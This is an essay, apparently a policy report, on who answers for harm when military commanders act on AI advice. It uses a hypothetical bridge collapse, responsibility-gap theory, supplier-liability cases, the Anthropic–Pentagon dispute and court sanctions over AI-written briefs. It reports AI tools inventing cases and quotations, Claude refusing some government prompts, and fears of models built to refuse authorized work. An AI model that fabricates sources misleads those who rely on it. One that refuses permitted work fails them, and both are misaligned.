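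This is less alarming than it sounds, because the same is true of many accidents that involve no AI. Matthias describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. Sparrow also accepted that wars involve accidents for which nobody is responsible. He objected to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. The argument for a responsibility gap in military advice therefore depends on how often blameless errors happen. A forecasting model whose errors regularly led to truck crews drowning would arguably fail Sparrow's test, except that after the first deaths someone would be at fault for continuing to use it.

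### Does the commander's accountability close the gap?

The legal scholar James Kraska argues that AI in weapons creates no gap in accountability, because a commander is always directly and individually accountable for every means of warfare the force employs. The commander answers to military and civilian superiors, who can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions. A river forecast may not be a means of warfare, but command accountability still covers it.

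Kraska and Sparrow are partly talking about different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the responsibility gap into four kinds, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarizes in a study of technology for emergencies. In a culpability gap, there is nobody to blame. In moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody was in a position to prevent it.

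Kraska's argument closes the accountability gaps, or at least requires someone to try to close them. The colonel can explain why the convoy used the ford, even if nobody can explain why the model got the river wrong. But the argument can't close a culpability gap, because an army's rule about who must answer for using the ford can't make that person deserve blame, any more than putting a teacher in charge of a classroom makes the teacher guilty of breaking a window.

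His answer still achieves something Sparrow wanted. Sparrow thought grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and the reasons for it. Command accountability gives them someone to ask, although the Pentagon has published no answer for the families in Minab.

Kraska's argument does little to close an active responsibility gap. The colonel was also accountable for the load ratings at the mill bridge, but being accountable for a job doesn't ensure that it gets done.

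### Command of the whole team

One way to prevent the harm is to change what commanders are supposed to control. Many writers on military AI call for "meaningful human control." In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think this is the wrong goal because it assumes a person closely managing a machine that can do little by itself. They would rather build on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and how much risk to accept, then trusting them to work out how. The commander states the intent, assigns roles, sets limits and monitors what happens.

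On this approach, the colonel would control the crossing by organizing the people and software involved, without needing to second-guess the forecast. The colonel could have posted a soldier by the ford with a radio and a marked pole, and ordered the convoy to stop if the water passed the mark. This would probably have saved the second truck, though not the first, because the river rose too fast. The colonel couldn't have foreseen the surge but could easily have foreseen that the river might rise, so blame for three of the deaths may be fair after all.

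The comparison with mission command has limits. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate software's ability to meet several of mission command's principles as "Yes and No." Commanders can trust subordinates to act on their own partly because subordinates, unlike models, answer for what they do.

### Taking responsibility for a machine

An army could also decide in advance who will be responsible for a model's decisions. In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht writes about how AI might advise a government on whether to go to war. Machines aren't moral agents, and so many people are involved that it is hard to attribute the machine's part in a decision to any one of them. Under "proxy responsibility," someone takes responsibility for the decisions of a person or machine that can't bear it. Sienknecht proposes adding an AI oversight body to the decision-making process so that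 individuals can take on this responsibility.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, made the simpler suggestion that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check," accepting responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous military robots do. In the case of the ford, a general at Army headquarters might accept responsibility for the forecasting model in this way.

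Both proposals have the advantage that somebody accepts responsibility before anything goes wrong. A general who knows he or she will answer for the model has a good reason to read the test report and ask about thaws. But accepting responsibility doesn't make someone at fault. If the general asked every sensible question and the model still failed, he or she may have to explain the failure or resign, without deserving blame for the drownings.

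The proxy also needs power over the model. A member of an oversight body who can't see a system's test results, delay it or withdraw it has only agreed to take the blame for its errors.

### The moral crumple zone

Air France Flight 447 flew into a storm on its way from Brazil to France in 2009. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while flying it by hand. All 228 people on board died. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish considers the crash the clearest example of a "moral crumple zone," her term for cases in which people blame a human who had only limited control over an automated system (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2016). The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the human takes the impact to protect the technology, as she explains in Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation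 fails?* (2016).

The best objection to making the colonel answer for the ford is that he or she could not have seen the error. The colonel didn't build the model, test it or approve it for use. If the Army removes the colonel and closes the case, the public learns that a commander made a bad decision, but the model stays in service and could repeat the error at the next thaw. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* has a similar example from emergency work, in which an operator takes the blame for approving a triage category he or she had no way to check.

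A colonel would be an unusual crumple zone, since a brigade commander has far more power than an operator at a screen. Command accountability is supposed to send questions up the chain of command, whereas in a crumple zone the blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest. But both can happen in the same army. In the Vincennes case, the head of Central Command wanted to censure the air-defense coordinator, not the captain. At the ford, the major is at least as exposed to blame as the colonel, because his name is on the recommendation.

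### Which sanctions strict accountability can justify

The reply to Elish is that commanders must answer for errors even when they are not at fault, as a condition of holding command. Officers accept a brigade knowing this, and in return they get the power to send people across a river in the dark, while the soldiers in the trucks had no say.

There is also a practical reason not to excuse commanders just because they didn't see an error. Afterwards, a superior may find it hard to tell whether a commander couldn't have seen the error or never looked for it. If "I couldn't have known" were a sufficient excuse, some commanders would deliberately avoid checking. Strict accountability requires them to show what they asked.

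This justifies some sanctions but not others, because sanctions make different claims about the person who receives them.

| What happens to the colonel | What it implies | Fair if nobody could have seen the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Has to explain the crossing to the general | The colonel held the command | Yes |
| Loses the brigade | The general no longer trusts the colonel to lead it | Sometimes |
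| Receives a formal reprimand | The colonel did something wrong | No |
| A court convicts the colonel | The colonel committed an offense | No |

A criminal conviction requires personal fault, which nobody can take on in advance as a term of employment. An officer who agreed, when taking command, to go to prison for undetectable errors would still be innocent of them.

Relief from command is harder to judge. The general might reasonably replace a colonel whose soldiers will no longer follow orders to cross a river, even if their distrust is unfair. But relief shouldn't be automatic. If an army removed commanders for every hidden error in a model's advice, other commanders would learn to avoid models, including ones that make fewer errors than their staffs.

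It would also help if the general put the reasons in writing and stated on the record that the general found no fault. Other officers usually assume that an officer relieved of command was at fault, and the colonel's career may never recover. Such a statement is easy to add, though it will probably comfort the colonel less than the general hopes.

Two conditions keep this arrangement from shifting blame for the model's failures onto a colonel who had little control over them. The colonel must have been able, in practice, to refuse the model's advice or delay the convoy, and the general must also question the officials who approved the model.

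### Unpredictable brilliance

The hidden errors discussed so far were all in advice that looked ordinary, but Simpson's chapter is mostly about advice that looks wrong and may be very good. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the experts watching. AlphaGo estimated the odds that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional judging the match, said that humans never play that move because it's bad, but it turned out to win the game.

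Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military systems to have it too. Much of their value would come from plans that neither side's officers would have thought of. He imagines a system that recommends sending a tank into a town, where an army would normally send soldiers on foot because tanks are vulnerable to infantry among buildings. The system may have calculated that the enemy has hardly any infantry there and that speed will decide the fight, but the commander may not be able to see this reasoning. If she rejects every plan that looks wrong to her, she loses much of the system's benefit, but if she accepts such plans, she sends people into danger for reasons she doesn't know.

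Simpson argues that the commander can judge a recommendation only by how reliable the system is in general, and that establishing this is mainly the job of the people who bought and approved it. He concludes that a commander who follows the official guidance on using the system is free of blame for the result. Responsibility moves to those who authorize and regulate the system, and possibly nobody is to blame. The commander would also lose her claim to praise when the plan works.

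General reliability may be a worse guide than Simpson suggests. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 980 are sound. Officers find 30 of the 1,000 surprising, and 15 of the 20 errors are among those 30. The system is right 98 percent of the time overall but only half the time when its recommendation is surprising. A commander should therefore ask how often its surprising recommendations have been right. Testers could measure this by having officers mark recommendations that surprise them before anyone knows the outcome, although it would take many exercises to collect enough.

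Go is also unusually easy to learn from. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a later version of the program played itself 4.9 million times. Simpson accepts that training can't reproduce a real enemy, who adapts.

A commander can sometimes check even surprising advice. If the tank plan depends on there being no infantry in the town, she can send a drone to look. Simpson notes that an unusual plan tends to make some soldiers safer at the expense of others. The commander can see who would bear the extra risk and ask whether that is acceptable, without knowing how the system arrived at the plan. AlphaGo would choose a 90 percent chance of winning narrowly over an 89 percent chance of winning by a lot. This hardly matters in Go, but a commander might well give up one percentage point to save a company of soldiers, and that choice is hers regardless of who approved the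 software.

Simpson goes further and argues that commanders have a duty to follow the system if their military knows that the system's plans achieve the mission at less risk. Patients may turn down a better treatment that nobody can explain to them, because they are risking only their own lives, but commanders are risking other people's. This argument is persuasive for a system that does better on average, but less so for a single strange plan, because Simpson also says that nobody can know beforehand whether that plan is safer than the usual one.

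Even afterwards, nobody can know whether the decision was right. Suppose the colonel sends in the tanks, six crew members die, and the brigade takes the town by noon. Under the infantry plan, twenty soldiers might have died, or none. Müller and colleagues see the same difficulty in advice to start a war, since no one can observe the peace that might have followed from the opposite advice. The general can still ask what the colonel knew about the town's defenders and why the system seemed suited to the job. If the colonel had refused the tanks and lost six soldiers on foot, the general would be no better able to judge the decision, but the colonel could have explained it more easily, because any officer can defend sending infantry into a town.

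## What do suppliers, data owners and the state answer for?

The plan for the mill bridge depended on a load rating, software that read the rating, a connection between the two, an official approval to use the software, and an order to have the ammunition across before dawn. Each of these came from someone other than the colonel, with duties of their own. Approving the plan didn't change those duties, because a brigade commander can't release a database manager in another command, or a software company, from their obligations.

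### Behind the staff

The owner of the source data is whoever is responsible for keeping a set of records correct. The owner must store incoming data, act on corrections, show the date of each entry and tell users what is missing. According to Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, headquarters at different levels may have access to different data, which can leave an AI system at one level with too little data. A superior can enforce the data owner's duty with an order or a bad evaluation, and a court-martial can punish neglect of an assigned duty.

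The developer owes competent design, honest testing and a warning about known weaknesses. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at a U.S. Army staff school, adapt the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one. In their version, you design the AI model that picks the track but never touch the lever, and they think you are still morally responsible for the people the trolley hits. They also point out that a model trained on the countryside may do badly if an army later uses it in a city, a weakness the developer should warn about. The developer may never learn that this has happened. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or alter a model already in use. The customer is the main party that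 can hold a developer to its duties, through the contract.

Integrators connect the model to a headquarters' existing systems. According to Müller and colleagues, they can be project managers, lawyers and human-factors specialists as well as engineers. They have to tell developers how people will really use the tool, and make sure users can understand and question what it displays. Müller and colleagues suggest that better work of this kind might have helped Japan before the Battle of Midway in 1942, when its navy reused codewords and American codebreakers uncovered its plans. At the mill bridge, an integrator should have asked which engineers' files the database left out. If the integrator is in the Army, superiors can enforce this duty. Otherwise, a contract manager can.

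The official who certifies the system should state what the tests covered and refuse approval for uses they didn't cover. Each time a new Claude model arrives, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test its security and evaluate its behavior, using prompts that imitate real work and comparing the results with human responses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise these evaluations. The Pentagon could therefore hardly claim that it had simply taken the supplier's word. In 2025 Claude also received high-level authorizations for cloud security, but these concern how well a system protects data, so a colonel who hears that a tool is "authorized" may have learned nothing about the quality of its advice on bridges. The certifying official's superiors can enforce this duty, and inspectors general and Congress's auditors can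 expose a failure to meet it.

Finally, the general set the deadline, which limits how many checks the staff can make. Whoever sets a deadline must either allow enough time for the important checks or openly admit that the staff will have to skip them. Ringquist and Thompson argue that commanders and staffs who repeatedly defer to AI, especially under time pressure, gradually lose the judgment they would need to question it. Only the general's own superior can enforce the duty that comes with setting the deadline. This is awkward because the general also judges whether the colonel was hasty, when the general's own deadline caused the haste.

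### What the contract promises

The contract for a planning tool largely determines what the supplier owes, though few colonels will read it. The standard federal terms for commercial products have long had suppliers promise that a product is fit for the purpose described in the contract, but excuse them from paying for consequential losses once the government has accepted it. Many AI agreements fall outside these terms, so outsiders often can't tell what a particular supplier has promised.

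The contract may describe a much narrower purpose than users have in mind. Suppose the contract for the crossing tool says the tool will "retrieve and summarize Army route data." The tool retrieved the 60-ton rating and summarized it, so the supplier has arguably done its job. But the major read that the bridge was "suitable for all brigade vehicles" and thought the software had assessed the bridge. Palantir's statement that it wasn't responsible for the data behind the Minab strike points to a similar gap.

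Sometimes the gap is harmless. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude instead of the version built for government, and the tool refused some of the agency's prompts. The users noticed because it stopped working. At the mill bridge the tool seemed to work perfectly, so nobody had a reason to look up what the supplier had promised.

The four soldiers' families can't enforce the contract because they aren't parties to it. The government can, but it may prefer not to sue a company whose software it still needs.

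### Why suppliers seldom pay

People who have no contract with a supplier can sue it for negligence or a defective product. In the United States, military suppliers have several defenses that makers of civilian products lack.

The best-known defense for suppliers comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash in training, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. But the government's contract required that design. The Supreme Court created a defense for such cases, which it restated in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). The supplier is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers.

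This defense may protect AI suppliers less than they hope, because it generally doesn't cover stock products or defects that the specifications didn't address. If the Army bought the crossing tool off the shelf and never specified how it should treat old ratings, *Boyle* would probably not help the supplier. It might help if the Army had insisted on hiding survey dates to keep the screen simple, and the supplier had warned that this was dangerous.

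The government has broader protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue it over its employees' negligence, but bars claims that arise from the military's combatant activities in wartime. A federal appeals court held in 1948 that supplying ammunition to fighting ships in a combat area was a combatant activity, so running an ammunition convoy near the front would probably count too. Since 1950 the Supreme Court has also barred service members from suing the government for injuries that arise from their service.

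Some lower courts extended the wartime protection to contractors. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court rejected the claims against both.

In April 2026 the Supreme Court limited this protection. Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, was responsible for supervising an Afghan employee who turned out to be a Taliban operative. In 2016 he detonated a suicide bomb at the base, killing five people and permanently disabling Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him. The Army's investigation found that Fluor had let the man walk around the base unescorted and check out tools he didn't need for his job, which he used to make the bomb. The Court ruled six to three that federal law did not block Hencely's suit, because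 the military had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct he was suing over. The Court did not find Fluor negligent, but Hencely can now try to prove that it was.

The families from the mill bridge could have a similar case if the contract required the tool to flag old ratings and it didn't. The victims of the strike on the clinic in the old dairy would have a harder case to make, because the Court left room for a defense where the conduct can fairly count as the military's own decision, and the colonel ordered that strike. The colonel's signature may protect the supplier by making the attack look like a military decision instead of a product failure.

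The ruling may still change how suppliers behave. In *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), Bloomberg Law expected defense contractors to reconsider how they handle risk and what they charge. If prices rise, taxpayers will cover part of the suppliers' new exposure. But a supplier that fears a lawsuit also has more reason to ask for clear instructions.

Secrecy can defeat a claim even when no other defense applies. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilian observers sued and asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report. It became public about half a century later, and it described maintenance failures but apparently contained little about the secret equipment.

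With AI, the most important evidence might be a log of what the model received and wrote, and the supplier may not have it either. The government version of Claude, for instance, records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see them. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in the Fluor case raised the problem from the government's side, warning that the company might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about wartime policy.

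### A supplier that may not limit use

A supplier can also try to reduce the risk by restricting how customers use its product. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use." Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the dispute led to its designation as a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11, the White House's June memorandum on AI, increased the pressure on suppliers by threatening to end the contracts of those that restrict government use.

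The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and their officers should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. The judge in California found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions, but even having to make that call during a battle would be strange. Command accountability supports the Pentagon here, because it would be unfair to make the colonel answer for a decision that a company could block.

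Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Michael that the limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes," and were not meant to second-guess how the department conducts operations. The company didn't believe Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, the limits are like the maximum load marked on a crane, which the maker sets without trying to run the building site.

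The courts have reached different results, partly because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On August 27 the judge in California ruled the designation under one law illegal and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges in the majority had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions. But they said that a company's motives don't matter under the law before them, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorized. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain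 risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who denied that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is the kind of risk the law covers.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the request, because it has reversed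 rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court decided who would answer for bad advice from Claude. It seems fair that a government which insists on choosing how to use a model should answer for that choice. An official who puts the model to a use its maker called unreliable has more to explain than one who had no warning. But the supplier should still answer for what it controls, such as defects in the model, whether it reports test results honestly and whether it passes on what it knows. An "any lawful use" clause shouldn't excuse those failures. Similarly, *Boyle* protects a supplier that followed the government's specifications only if it warned the government of dangers it knew about.

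It is harder to decide whether a supplier is to blame for selling a model it expects the customer to misuse. The supplier could have refused to sell. But Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions, and a company that supplies a model under compulsion has a much better excuse than one that sells it for profit.

The same issue could arise with an ordinary planning tool. Driving a 40-ton truck over a bridge is lawful, so a contract term that banned using the tool to assess whether a bridge is safe might conflict with an "any lawful use" clause. The supplier could instead state in its test report that it had never tested the tool on bridge safety. The Army would then decide whether to use the tool for that purpose, and would be responsible if it ignored the statement.

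### When the state answers

Under international law, a state answers for its armed forces whether or not any individual is guilty. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare makes a state responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces, and Additional Protocol I repeats the rule. Victims therefore don't have to find out whether the colonel, the major or a database manager was at fault. The state can't avoid responsibility by showing that a contractor's software picked the target, since its own forces carried out the attack.

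The state must still have broken a rule. In the first version of the dairy strike, the charity had moved in overnight and the brigade had made a reasonable check, so the state may not have broken one. It would then have no legal duty to compensate anyone for the nineteen deaths. In the version with a warning about a fourteen-month-old image, the state would probably owe reparation, which can include compensation, an apology and assurances that it won't happen again.

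A state can arguably also be in breach even when none of its officers is. Keeping a national target database up to date, for example, was feasible for the state but not for the colonel. A court that asked what was feasible for the state as a whole might therefore find that the state failed to take precautions, even if no inquiry could attribute that failure to one person.

Victims may still find it very hard to collect anything. Governments usually bring such claims against each other. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655 in 1989, and the two countries settled in 1996 before the judges ruled on the merits. That court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. Victims who sue in American courts face the exception for combatant activities. Foreign courts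 usually can't hear their claims, because states are immune from one another's courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue it in Italian courts.

Even a successful claimant may learn little, because a government can pay without disclosing who approved the attack or why. State responsibility also does almost nothing for the families from the mill bridge, because the law of war mainly protects enemies and civilians. The families would receive military death benefits, which don't depend on fault or require anyone to explain the crossing.

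### Dividing the mill bridge

Suppose the inquiry into the crossing looks at everyone who shaped the recommendation, and finds a failure at nearly every step.

| Who | What the inquiry finds | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Cut the rating to 30 tons but left the report in their own files | Their commander, or a court-martial if they neglected an assigned duty |
| Database manager | Never asked the engineers for new ratings | The manager's superiors |
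| Developer | Let the tool call the bridge "suitable" without showing the survey's date | The Army under the contract, and possibly the families in court |
| Integrator | Never asked which records the database lacked | The Army or the integrator's employer |
| Certifying official | Approved the tool for route planning after testing only its travel times | The official's superiors |
| General | Set the dawn deadline without asking what checks it ruled out | The general's superior |
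| Major | Submitted the plan without checking the rating | The colonel |
| Colonel | Approved the crossing after asking whether the bridge would hold | The general |

Each person on this list has to explain a different decision, so accountability can't be divided into percentages, with the colonel given whatever is left over. Courts sometimes divide damages this way, because several defendants may have to share one bill and whatever the developer pays reduces what the others owe. But even if the database manager fully explains why the rating was out of date, the general still won't know why the colonel thought that saving three hours was worth the risk.

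Finding more people at fault doesn't make any one of them less to blame either. If two sentries fall asleep at the same gate, each is as much at fault as if he had been there alone. The colonel's fault depends on what the colonel did, which was to ask the right question and accept a credible answer. That was already a fairly good defense before anyone found the engineers' report, and it gets no better if the inquiry finds six more people who failed. A colonel who had asked nothing couldn't use their failures as an excuse.

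The list matters more for investigating the error and fixing it. The general can question the colonel and the major, but someone else has to investigate the general's deadline. The engineers and the database manager may belong to other commands, and only the Army's contract officials can press the developer. Until one of these people corrects the database, the next brigade to ask about the mill bridge will get the same 60-ton rating.

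## What would make a signature evidence of judgment?

The colonel's signature on the crossing plan proves that the colonel approved it, but not that the colonel asked about the bridge. American lawyers work under a rule meant to make a signature prove more than approval. Since 2023, judges have been applying that rule to documents written with AI, and their rulings show what people who sign AI-assisted work can owe to those who rely on it.

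### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a civil case in federal trial court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as the lawyer knows after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." A judge can penalize a lawyer who made no such inquiry, but only as much as needed to deter a repeat.

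The best-known AI case began with Roberto Mata's injury suit against the airline Avianca. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wasn't admitted to practice in the federal court that took over the case, so Schwartz wrote the main brief and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it. ChatGPT had invented several of the court decisions that Schwartz cited, and Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them when they looked. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, had read the draft for "flow" and grammar but hadn't looked up any of the decisions.

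In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. He found bad faith and sanctioned the two lawyers and their firm. He added that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem early instead of defending the invented cases they had cited.

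In some courts, a lawyer can break Rule 11 without bad faith. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, a lawyer named Sandeep Seth asked ChatGPT for helpful precedents and told it to play a judge and write an order in his client's favor. It supplied fake quotations and a fake case. Four other lawyers signed the briefs without knowing he had used ChatGPT. The court held that all five had broken the rule, because the duty to inquire is "nondelegable."

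The court then set penalties according to what each lawyer had done. It fined Seth $5,000 and removed him from the case. It fined two senior lawyers $3,000 each for signing the briefs without reading them. It did not penalize Michael Doell, a junior lawyer whom nobody had expected to check Seth's work. David Cooper, the local lawyer who filed the briefs, had read them in full, noticed nothing odd and trusted the people who wrote them. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026) reports fines of $1,000 to $5,000, so Cooper's was presumably $1,000.

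Cooper's position was close to the colonel's, although the colonel did ask a question. If the Army applied the Kansas ruling literally, every commander would have to check the load rating in person, and no brigade could function. The ruling fits the major better, because he vouches for the plan's facts. Trusting a model because it has been right before is not an inquiry, just as trusting a colleague of 25 years is not.

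The two senior lawyers argued that they had no reason to suspect AI in Seth's drafts because their firm prohibited it. The court answered that a ban without training, enforcement or checking wouldn't prevent a repeat, partly because it doesn't bind lawyers from outside the firm. Similarly, a brigade's ban on AI wouldn't cover reports from other headquarters.

Penalties haven't stopped lawyers from filing material that AI made up. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Elrod cited a database that by then listed 239 American cases of such filings by lawyers. Another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, sanctioned two lawyers whose filings included more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's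 *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* reports that the Sixth Circuit said in April 2026 that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use."

A ruling from August 2026 is closer to the mill bridge, because the AI's text was wrong but contained no invented cases. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a patent case before Judge Choe-Groves, a lawyer used an AI tool to draft a brief. He edited it by jumping from section to section, believed he had covered everything, and missed a one-page section that took a position his client had never taken. When he found the mistake, he told the opposing lawyers, and the two sides then told the court. Choe-Groves imposed no penalty, although the other side had already spent time answering the mistaken argument.

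### Where the comparison with command breaks down

The lawyers in Kansas had 24 days to answer the other side's motions, and the court thought Seth, who was caring for dying relatives, would have had good cause for an extension. The colonel can't get more time that way, because the enemy won't wait for a decision.

A citation is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can look up a case in a public database within minutes. The engineers' file on the mill bridge wasn't public, and the intelligence behind a strike is usually secret even from most of the headquarters. For some advice, such as a forecast of where the enemy will attack, there is nothing to look up.

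The biggest difference is that the enemy has no reason to point out the brigade's mistakes and would benefit if a truck fell through a bridge. Avianca's lawyers had every reason to find the fake cases and tell the judge. Even in court, though, this check is unreliable. The ABA Journal describes a case in which the court sanctioned a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't pointed them out.

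Finally, a court can strike a bad brief from the record and let the lawyers file a corrected one, but an army can't undo a bridge collapse. An army therefore needs more checking before the signature than a court does, and usually has less time for it.

### Unverified input

The Pentagon already has a rule of this kind for programmers. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), took effect on September 8. It holds developers accountable for AI-generated code and classes that code as "unverified input," which must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. A human must approve AI-generated changes to anything critical to safety or security. Each project also keeps a record of the models, versions and significant datasets it used to generate or test the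 software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, read the instruction as suggesting that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly.

The label "unverified input" would have fit the sentence that called the mill bridge "suitable for all brigade vehicles." With that label, the sentence would have entered the plan as a claim that somebody still had to confirm.

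GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* quotes a Navy software lead who says his teams reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it goes into use. That figure might mean the AI writes poor code, but it also suggests that someone is reading it. Code is easier to verify than advice, though, because developers can run it before anyone depends on it. The brigade could test the crossing only by sending the first truck.

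The instruction arguably applies to the crossing tool itself. It calls for performance benchmarks that each "AI-enabled capability" must meet before deployment and that somebody must keep monitoring. But a benchmark for travel times alone might satisfy this requirement and leave the load ratings untested.

Earlier Pentagon guidance on generative AI makes all personnel accountable for decisions they make with its help, but only advises them to cross-check its output, according to DefenseScoop. The Pentagon is more definite about images, and ExecutiveGov reports that its public affairs offices should say when they have used generative AI to create or edit one. A plan to send a convoy over a bridge would therefore not need the label that a retouched photo of the convoy would.

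### Proposals for military advice

Two sets of proposals deal directly with decision support. One comes from CSET, a research center at Georgetown, and the other was written by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Other ideas come from the courts or follow from the ways approved advice has already gone wrong.

Elrod's court once proposed requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that no generative AI had helped prepare it or that a person had checked the AI's text for accuracy. The court dropped the idea after receiving 13 comments, many of them objecting that existing rules already required accuracy. On a military staff, disclosing the use of AI would correct a commander's false belief about who checked what, provided the staff state what the software did and what they did afterwards.

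*Dated sources.* Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that outdated data can carry through into decisions to use force, but they don't recommend putting a date beside each fact. The software instruction's record of datasets identifies each dataset but not the age of its entries. Dates would have exposed the errors at the mill bridge and probably the one in Minab. The reader also needs to know what has changed since the source was dated. A survey from November looks fine unless a note beside it says that the river flooded in April.

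Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a specific person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They also want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. Command accountability already supplies the accountable person, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has checked anything. The Kansas briefs carried five lawyers' names, yet nobody had checked any of the citations. Such a failure would be visible in a record that named the person who checked each critical fact, much as Australia documents each transfer of accountability for a system.

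If the form has a line for dissent, somebody has to ask a captain whether she disagrees with the major's plan. This would catch errors that one person suspects and nobody else hears about. The Kansas court said Doell's superiors had put him in an "untenable position," because he was a junior lawyer editing the work of a man with thirty years' experience, and a captain who doubts a major's plan is in a similar position. War on the Rocks proposes a machine version, in which an AI "red team" continuously challenges targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Rank wouldn't deter such a system from objecting, but if it read the same database it would probably accept the same figure of 60 tons.

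Rosen and Anderson-Samways set no maximum number of approvals per hour, but their demand for careful review implies one. If each target goes through three ten-minute reviews, 1,000 targets a day need 500 hours of review, or 63 officers working eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with ten reviewers would have to strike fewer targets or admit that its reviews were not careful. CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their forces may use a system, which would let the colonel exempt routine deliveries from such a cap.

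*Trained and certified users.* CSET recommends thorough training for operators, examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and regular certification of whole units. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also train the commanders who rely on the output. Training addresses the major's mistaken belief that the software had assessed the bridge. Repeated certification could also catch changes made after a single course, such as a new model behind the same interface.

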